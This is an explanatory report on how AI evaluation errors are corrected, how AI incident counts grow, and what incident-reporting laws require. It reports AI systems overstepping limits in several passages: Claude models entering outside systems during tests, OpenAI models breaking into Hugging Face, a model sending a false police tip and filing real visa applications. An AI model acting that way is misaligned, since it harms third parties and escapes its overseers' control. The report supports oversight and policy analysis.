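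These changelogs give dates, usually reasons, and often both the old and the new figure. The original documents are harder to find. An earlier version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which includes changes only up to 10 February, is still online at a different address. Someone who reads that copy can't tell that later corrections exist.

### Figures that changed without notice

OpenAI, by contrast, changed the hallucination rate (the share of answers in which the model made something up) in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it back. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement from 3 September 2026 for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The rate was given as 4.2% at 2:23 pm, 2% by 5:20 pm, and 4.2% again the next day.

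The reported score for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's version of the cybersecurity test ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Fortune it was considering restoring the lower score because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that customers can't buy. That reason makes sense for a product comparison, but the higher score might be better for a safety evaluation, which is meant to measure what the model could do at its most capable.

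OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance users can get. Some changes favoured a competitor, and small differences between test runs are normal. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that figures changed around a launch, but wanted companies to report how they had changed the test. OpenAI gave its reasons only when a reporter asked. Without the Internet Archive's copies, the earlier numbers would have been very hard to recover.

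### A revised risk rating

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic raised the estimate because of a series of incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

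The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed the rating because it had become less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". The nearest equivalent in a journal would be an expression of concern rather than a correction.

Readers would struggle to tell when Anthropic's rating of alignment risk changed. In June, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described the risk as "low" and implied that this rating was not new. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the same rating but presents it as a change, describing the risk as "low rather than very low".

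According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report also retroactively changed Anthropic's earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic made the change after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests.

### How these corrections compare with a retraction

| Correction | Permanent identifier | Public notice | Stated reason | Independent decision-maker | Central registry |
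|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal retraction | yes | yes | usually | usually the editor | Retraction Watch Database |
| SWE-bench Verified | no | yes | yes, in detail | no | none |
| METR's time horizons | only for the original paper | yes | yes | no | none |
| Anthropic's system cards | no | yes, inside the card | mostly | no | none |
| OpenAI's Astra figures | no | no | only to the press | no | none |
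| Anthropic's risk rating | no | yes | yes | no | none |

The organisations do best at stating reasons. OpenAI's post on SWE-bench Verified and METR's post on regularisation both explain an error well enough for a reader to work out its effect. Journals often do worse. Oppenlaender's comparison of ten publishers found that 94% of IEEE's retractions (9,526 of 10,094) come with little or no information about the cause.

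None of the five corrections was decided by an independent party. METR is independent of the companies whose models it tests, but it was correcting its own work, like an author correcting a paper. OpenAI had a different conflict of interest with SWE-bench Verified, because its competitors also reported scores on the benchmark it was judging. That conflict is less worrying because OpenAI's evidence was specific enough for others to check.

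The lack of independence matters most when errors go uncorrected, because no editor can overrule a developer that leaves an error in its system card. Every correction described here was either one the organisation was willing to publish or one a journalist happened to catch.

Nobody appears to keep a registry of corrected AI evaluations. The nearest thing is ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. In July 2026 it recorded 251 sentence-level changes to the system card for Claude Sonnet 5. ConductAtlas stores a number for each version and a hash of its text, so a reader can check whether a copy matches that version. This partly makes up for the lack of a permanent identifier.

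However, ConductAtlas tracks edits, which are a poor measure of errors. Most of the 251 changes were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and the service found no apparent change to the safety findings. Anthropic's correction about which part of its monitoring system testers had examined was one item in a list of four. A useful registry would need someone to read and classify each change, as Retraction Watch's staff do with retraction notices.

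### A channel for outsiders

People who find a fault in an AI system have no equivalent of PubPeer or a journal editor to report it to. They can email the developer, who may never reply, or complain on social media.

Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues proposed an alternative in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies often pay outsiders to find and report weaknesses. The proposal has three parts:

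- a standard flaw report, with the details that a developer needs to reproduce the problem and judge how urgent it is
- a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith
- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to every affected developer and publish what each one did about them

Models with similar training data or designs often share flaws, so an outsider who finds a way around one company's safeguards may have found a way around several. Without the coordination centre, the outsider would have to contact each company separately. In April 2025 the team was planning a prototype website for flaw reports and discussing a trial of the centre with possible partners.

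Flaw reports mainly concern AI systems rather than evaluations, and fixing a system doesn't automatically correct its published evaluation. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with fraud, and an outsider finds a simple phrasing that gets the model to help nearly every time. The developer might fix the model within a week and close the report, but leave the 99% figure in the card. For the evaluation to be corrected too, the report would need a field for the published claim it contradicts, and the centre would have to ask the developer about that claim.

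Outsiders also can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the GPT-6 Astra card gives barely any details about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. A PubPeer commenter can compare images in a published paper, but nobody can recheck a test score without the questions or the answers. METR's published code and data make its work much easier to check, although most of its tasks are private too.

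### Do corrections reach the people who relied on the original?

Retractions often fail to reach readers. *Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2021) describes a fraudulent trial of two blood pressure drugs that the Lancet retracted in 2009. By January 2021 other papers had cited it 932 times, including 173 times after the retraction. A 2014 review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, used the trial's data without mentioning the retraction. British and Australian clinical guidelines then incorporated that review.

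Papers that cite retracted work often don't mention the retraction. Two studies that Schneider and colleagues cite give rates:

- The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel fabricated data for dozens of papers. After their retraction, other researchers cited his 20 most-cited papers 102 times, and 78.4% of those citations treated the findings as sound.
- The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine each retracted a prominent Covid-19 paper in June 2020. In a sample of 200 papers citing them, Science magazine found that more than half didn't mention the retraction.

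These were famous cases that newspapers covered, so the rates for ordinary retractions may well be worse. Schneider and colleagues trace the problem to several causes. Publishers' websites and other databases don't always mark retracted papers, and researchers keep old PDFs, which don't change when a paper is retracted. Most publishers also don't check the reference lists of new manuscripts for retracted work.

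Publishers' practices also affect how soon readers get a warning and how much they learn from it. Oppenlaender's data show large differences:

| Publisher | Median days from publication to retraction | Expressions of concern, as a share of all the publisher's notices | Retractions behind a paywall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 41 | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| ACM | 189 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Hindawi | 480 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
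| Elsevier | 558 | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| Springer Nature | 643 | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| IOS Press | 651 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Taylor & Francis | 758 | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| SAGE | 818 | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Wiley | 940 | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| PLOS | 1,568 | 15.4% | 0.0% |

IEEE retracts papers fastest but rarely explains why, so a researcher who has built on one of them may learn that it's unreliable without learning which part. PLOS typically takes more than four years, but it often warns readers with an expression of concern, and SAGE does so even more often. ACM's low median of 189 days can be misleading because it mostly reflects the single incident behind nearly all its retractions.

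Nobody has measured how often people rely on an AI evaluation after its correction, but SWE-bench Verified gives some idea. Anthropic's June 2026 card still included scores on it four months after OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting them, alongside scores on SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's recommended replacement. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as allowing comparisons with older models. Continued use of a flawed benchmark doesn't prove that the user missed the correction. Similarly, some authors cite a retracted paper to discuss its retraction.

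Errors can also spread from one developer's documents to another's. Anthropic says in its June card that its figures for competitors' models generally come from the competitors' own published results or public leaderboards. If a competitor later corrects a score, the old number stays in Anthropic's table until somebody updates it. Journals have started to use software that checks references against lists of retracted papers. Nobody can build the same tool for system cards without a registry of corrected evaluations.

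### Corrections after a release

Scientists may cite a paper for decades, so even a late retraction can prevent some harm. The most important use of a safety evaluation is in deciding whether to release a model, and a developer usually makes that decision before outsiders see the evaluation. Even a prompt public correction therefore usually comes too late to affect the decision.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a clear example. Anthropic released it in early February 2026, and every known correction to the evidence about it came later:

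- 17 February and 6 March: Anthropic lowered several of its scores.
- 23 February: OpenAI announced the faults in SWE-bench Verified, part of which Anthropic had used to test the model's autonomy.
- 3 March: METR corrected its time horizons, including the one for Opus 4.6 that it had published on 20 February.
- August: Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, before the release.

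Most of these would probably not have changed the decision, because the score changes were tiny. The faults in SWE-bench Verified could have mattered more, but Anthropic had already concluded that its benchmarks could no longer rule out dangerous autonomy, because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds. It relied mainly on staff impressions instead. None of the 16 employees it surveyed believed that the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

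The January incident is harder to dismiss because a record of it existed when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6, though nobody had recognised it. Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, after an automated search of about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the January incident, the fourth, only while preparing material for METR. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, which gave the models internet access. Incidents of this kind later led Anthropic to raise its risk rating, so earlier discovery might have changed the assessment of Opus 4.6. It might not have stopped the release, since Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1 with the higher rating.

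The eleven-month gap in the biological and chemical classifiers raises a similar but larger problem because it could affect the evidence for several releases. Anthropic published system cards in November 2025 and in February, April and June 2026. Correcting one rating in August doesn't show which earlier decisions depended on that rating.

Time pressure before a release makes errors more likely. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. The company saw no significant danger in this case but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand. Journals also make mistakes under pressure, as the Covid-19 retractions showed, but a paper's deadline doesn't coincide with a product launch.

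A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still act on a late correction by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. Anthropic changed one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards two days after release and updated the card to match. A developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded, so it would need to find any serious error before releasing a model for download.

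## How fast are recorded AI incidents growing?

Nobody keeps a registry of corrected safety evaluations, but several organisations list AI incidents. The AI Incident Database has 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that pace the annual number doubles about every 1.6 years, roughly twice as fast as the number of retracted papers. This estimate is much less reliable than the retraction estimates because it depends on very few years of data, on what journalists choose to cover, and on what a few editors have time to process.

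### How a news story becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a news article or other public document to the database, but few people do so regularly. Paeth and colleagues thank 96 named submitters for more than 3,300 reports, an average of about 34 each.

An editor then decides whether the report describes harm, or near harm, that involved an AI system. If the harm hasn't happened yet, the editor files the report separately as an "issue". The database's founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the team still constantly refines the admission criteria after eight years, so the count could rise or fall without any change in how AI systems behave.

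The editor also checks whether the event is already on file, and either adds the report to the existing incident or gives the incident a new number. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, an average of 4.4 reports per incident. Self-driving cars averaged 7.5 reports per incident and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) only 3.8, so a chart of reports would overstate self-driving cars' share of incidents.

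The editors have to judge what counts as one event. They made two entries for two delivery robots from different companies that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart in 2026. They made one entry for Waymo robotaxis that drove into closed construction zones in two states, and one for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

Each incident is dated by when it happened rather than when it was recorded. Annual totals therefore keep changing long after the year ends, much as the number of retractions among papers published in a given year keeps growing.

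The AI Incident Database can include only incidents that become public. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that US law requires airlines to report accidents, but no such rule covered AI when the project began, so the editors relied on incidents notable enough for the press. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those. He also thinks closer media scrutiny explains part of the rise in recorded incidents. Developers could fill some of the gaps, but *From Incidents to Insights* reports that when the editors began recording official responses to incidents, they found very few.

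### The OECD monitor and the MIT tracker

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors to collect incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total, and averaged 326 a month over six months. That six-month average is about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025.

Duplicates probably explain part of the difference. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a search of the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and stories about no particular event, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The rise fell from almost tenfold to threefold, and four cases are too few to show a trend. Lawsuits kept these cases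 in the news, so duplicates may be less common for other topics.

Human editors reduce this problem but don't remove it. The same search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were individual cases. Three were reports of safety tests, and three were broader stories, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association.

The MIT tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by severity, cause and type of risk, but doesn't collect incidents itself. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) also uses that database's figures, which it takes from Stanford HAI. Increases in all three sources are therefore not independent evidence of growth, because they come from the same dataset. The OECD monitor collects incidents separately, but it also depends on the news,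 so more reporting about AI would increase both its count and the AI Incident Database's.

Language models make it practical to classify more than a thousand incidents, but the categories are hard to apply. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the EU risk level, four of the eight models tested agreed with the experts' final ratings less often than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts' ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That result may overstate the model's accuracy, because the team used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions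 and to test them.

Trends in severity therefore deserve more caution than trends in the total. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* also warns that an incident can appear under several types of harm, so adding up the categories counts some incidents more than once.

### Estimating the doubling time

The growth rate from 2024 to 2025 is ln(362 / 233) = 0.44 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / 0.44, or about 1.6 years.

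It is fair to compare the total number of AI incidents with the number of retracted papers, which doubles every 3.3 or 3.4 years, but not with the share of papers retracted, because nobody has divided the incident totals by the amount of AI use, which has also grown quickly.

Growth is slower over a longer window. Stanford HAI reports that the annual number of incidents stayed below 100 until 2022. If there were just under 100 in 2021, the growth rate from then to 2025, when there were 362, was ln(362 / 100) / 4 = 0.32 a year, which is a doubling time of 2.2 years. Any lower number for 2021 would mean faster growth, so 2.2 years is the upper limit on the doubling time for this period.

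The running total is another way to check the growth rate, because under steady exponential growth it eventually grows at the same rate as the annual number of incidents. The AI Incident Database held slightly more than 750 incidents in August 2024, and its numbering had reached 1697 by 21 September 2026 (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). These figures imply a doubling time of about 1.8 years.

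The AI Incident Database's editors reported adding "over sixty" incidents in June and July 2025, and they added 148 from May to July 2026. The monthly average rose from a little over 30 to 49.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents by year of event | 2024 to 2025 | 1.6 years |
| Incidents by year of event | 2021 to 2025 | at most 2.2 years |
| Running total of entries | August 2024 to September 2026 | 1.8 years |
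| New entries per month | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | at least 1.3 years |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they all come from the same database. Even if incidents occurred independently, the 95% interval for the growth rate between 2024 and 2025 would run from 0.28 to 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 to 2.5 years. The true interval is wider because entries come in clusters, as retractions do.

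Two annual totals also can't show whether growth is exponential. A straight line through 233 and 362 rises by 129 incidents a year and reaches about 1,000 in 2030, while an exponential curve through the same points reaches about 3,300. Venturini and colleagues had thirty years of retraction data to distinguish such curves. The incident series officially starts in 2012, but the database opened to the public only in November 2020, so its editors had to add earlier incidents retrospectively. The database has five full years of data since it opened.

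### Old events in a new batch

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incidents that the editors added between May and July 2026. Many of them happened much earlier:

| Date of the event | Incidents added in May–July 2026 |
|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | 56 |
| January–April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2020–2024 | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

Only 38% of the 148 new entries describe incidents that happened in those three months. Counting all of them as the quarter's incidents would overstate the recorded number by a factor of more than two and a half.

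The older events also change the growth rate. Stanford HAI published its totals in April, before the editors added these incidents. If its figures were up to date then, the new entries raise the totals from 233 to 237 for 2024 and from 362 to 403 for 2025. The growth rate becomes ln(403 / 237) = 0.53 a year, so one quarter of routine editing shortened the estimated doubling time by almost a fifth, from 1.6 to 1.3 years.

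A tenth of the batch came from one editor's search for incidents in Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's June 2026 election and began searching the local press, working backwards in time. Fifteen of the new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, and six of those describe events from 2025. Fourteen of the 15 are about political influence, a category that would otherwise have had 11 new entries instead of 25.

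Batch retractions also raise retraction counts, but the papers in a batch usually share a cause, such as a paper mill. The Kosovo entries form a cluster mainly because Atherton searched there. A similar search might find just as many incidents in other small countries whose news rarely reaches the English-language press. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a place.

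### What the entries describe

Atherton sorted the 148 incidents into ten groups:

| Group | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy, news and other formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual deepfakes and related abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, reputation and other misuse of synthetic media | 12 |
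| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Government power and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

The five groups that contain scams, deepfakes, political fakes and errors in formal records account for 95 incidents, or 64% of the list. In many of these cases, the AI system did what its user wanted and the harm came from the user, as when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to demand a ransom.

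Failures of frontier models, the most capable ones available, are a small part of the total. Only two titles describe a leading developer's model causing trouble during the developer's own tests. In one, OpenAI models reportedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted test material on public websites. A broader definition that included every incident in the chatbot and agent groups would raise the count to 22. If that count had stayed the same while every other kind of incident doubled, the total would still have risen by 85%.

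The total is even less informative about published research. Eleven of the entries concern court cases, mostly over invented citations or quotations. None of the 148 titles mentions a journal article, although many published papers also contain invented references. News outlets report on judges who sanction lawyers for invented citations but seldom on journals that correct them.

Deepfakes also had a large effect on the database's long-run growth. Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents up to September 2025, about a quarter of all incidents in the database, with almost none before 2023. Like the worldwide retraction rate, the total combines groups that grow at very different speeds, so its doubling time shouldn't be used to forecast any one group.

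### Checking the count against crash reports

Self-driving cars allow a rare test of how well news-based counts match actual incidents, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing on public roads. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

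The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12. Allowing for a delay of up to six months between them raised the correlation only to 0.20. The researchers also used the same rules to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once for each series. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, because California's figures include minor bumps that no newspaper would report. The database also covers other states and includes Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which need a human supervisor. It might still capture most serious crashes. But the result is a strong reason not to treat month-to-month changes in the database as changes in the number of accidents. Self-driving cars also get more press attention per incident than most AI systems.

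### From the event to the database

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* defines reporting lag as the time from an incident to the publication of the first report about it. Abraham and colleagues found a mean lag of 170 days for self-driving cars and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. Comparing a mean with a median exaggerates the contrast, since a few incidents that surface years later can greatly raise the mean without affecting the median. Still, the deepfake figure is far below the 2.4 years that journals typically take to retract a paper. A deepfake scam often becomes news as soon as someone notices it, whereas a retraction has to wait for an editor's decision.

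Reporting lag doesn't include the time between the first report and the database entry, which can be much longer. Police in Maryland wrongfully arrested a woman in June 2021, allegedly based on a facial recognition match, and the incident entered the database almost five years later.

For incidents inside AI companies, most of the delay can come before any report exists. Anthropic's disclosures about Claude models that entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests show how this happens:

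- **January 2026:** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to an outside system.
- **30 July:** Anthropic discloses three other intrusions.
- **End of July:** Atherton's list stops at Incident 1618, before the editors have processed several recent cases involving AI agents.
- **11 August:** Atherton publishes the list and notes that those cases are now in the database.
- **August:** Anthropic finds the January intrusion.
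- **By 9 September:** Anthropic has disclosed the January intrusion too.

Atherton doesn't name the late-July cases. If Anthropic's three intrusions were among them, the editors entered them within 12 days of the disclosure. The January intrusion became public between six and just over eight months after it happened, so the database couldn't have included it sooner.

Editors sometimes take longer to add an incident. The database dates Incident 1613, a separate case involving Claude Mythos Preview's posts on public websites, to 7 April 2026. Incident 1611 happened on 24 July, so if the editors number entries in order, they added Incident 1613 at least 108 days after it happened.

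Grouping affects the count here too. The three intrusions disclosed in July had the same cause, so an editor could reasonably record them as three incidents or as one incident with two "variants".

Companies may know of far more incidents than the public databases contain. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of 26 September 2026 that AI agents had been involved in tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Five days earlier, the AI Incident Database had reached only number 1697, after nearly eight years of collecting. Many of the companies' cases might not meet the database's definition of an incident. But if its editors received the details and gave each case its own number, the database could grow more than tenfold at once, even if AI agents had become no more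 dangerous.

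## What must AI developers report by law?

California and the European Union require AI developers to report their worst incidents to authorities, including some that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. New York will do the same from January 2027. These laws won't soon produce public data on how the number of incidents changes over time, because the reports are confidential and no authority appears to have published how many it has received. California's threshold is also too high to cover the best-known AI incident of 2026.

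### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These "frontier developers" must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and death or injury results
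- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. So if an incident hurts nobody and does modest damage, developers must report it only if it involves deception.

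Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. They may add later findings to a report but don't have to. Members of the public can also file reports through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

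Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for them.

The threshold was publicly tested in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. State officials said the break-in didn't have to be reported, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. A model that attacks another company also isn't necessarily deceiving its own developer.

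In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the same break-in, calling it "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state can therefore sue a developer over an incident that was not serious enough to require a report.

California may lower the threshold. Two days after the lawsuit, the governor's office published recommendations (2026) that include expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), so a wider duty passed in 2027 would normally start in January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect sooner with a two-thirds vote.

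### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026. Her office said at the signing that large developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also created a state office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

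*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as the inspiration for similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The idea behind these frameworks is that companies design their own safety practices and the government checks what they claim.

Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act covers too little. It identifies frontier models by the computing power and money spent on training them, which is a poor guide to what an AI agent can do once somebody connects it to a bank account. It also relies on developers to notice incidents, but they may never find out about those that happen when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

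### Two duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models and another for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or medical devices. Both depend on a "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
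- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much wider than California's because it includes rights and has no billion-dollar minimum.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk.

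A voluntary code of practice sets more precise requirements. Companies that sign it promise to report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They also promise to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They agree to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public incident databases, so a volunteer editor's database entry could lead to an official report.

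OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

The reporting duty for high-risk systems, in Article 73, has not yet started. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

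| | California | New York | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who reports | developers of models above 10^26 operations | large frontier developers | providers of models with systemic risk | providers of the systems |
| What is reportable | four kinds of critical safety incident | similar to California | serious incidents | serious incidents |
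| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | "without undue delay"; 2–15 days under the code | 15 days, or 2 or 10 days for the gravest cases |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office | national market surveillance authority |
| Made public | anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | nothing yet | no routine publication | no routine publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | set by each member state |

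*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counted four jurisdictions with reporting laws specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. China's rule has a different purpose, since it requires companies to report "illegal content".

The deadlines are much shorter than the 2.4 years that journals typically take to retract a paper. However, they start only when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to discover one. Anthropic took until August 2026 to find an intrusion that one of its models had carried out in January. If SB 53 had covered that intrusion, a report in late August could still have met the 15-day deadline.

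*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar delay. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

### Federal guidance and bills

The US government has asked for more reports than the states require, but most of its requests are not legally binding. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process.

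Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. If an attacker tricked the agent into those actions, the event doesn't count. The practices also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. They would not meet SB 53's threshold unless the model had also deceived its developer.

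Congress has not passed any of the three major bills that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None would override stronger state laws.

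### Why there is no public count

Cal OES's page explains how to submit a report but doesn't give the number received. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

The first official figures could come in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services has to start sending the legislature and governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information". SB 53 doesn't require the report to include a total, and the report covers only incidents the office has reviewed. The office has to review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so a total could rise simply because staff reviewed more public reports.

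Even a complete count would be of little use at first, because such serious incidents should be rare. Suppose the expected number of reportable incidents in California is 0.5 in 2026 and doubles every year, reaching 4 in 2029. If incidents occur independently, there is a 61% chance of none in the first year and a 37% chance of none in the second. Nobody could estimate a doubling time from so few incidents, although the underlying growth would be much faster than the growth in retractions.

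An AI authority could publish how many confidential reports it receives without naming a company. The US Office of Research Integrity keeps most allegations of scientific misconduct confidential but publishes how many it receives, which allowed Fanelli to measure their growth.

### The law on scientific errors

No general law requires a scholarly journal to retract a flawed paper. COPE's guidelines are professional rules, and an editor who ignores them doesn't normally risk a fine. But when an editor does retract a paper, the retraction notice is public and identifies the paper.

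The law mainly covers researchers' conduct, mostly in publicly funded work. A US university that takes money from the Public Health Service must look into credible allegations of misconduct and notify the Office of Research Integrity when it decides a formal investigation is warranted. If the office confirms misconduct, it can publish the researcher's name and seek to bar them from federal funding for some years. These rules generally don't apply to a company that pays for its own study, although other laws may, as they do for drug trials.

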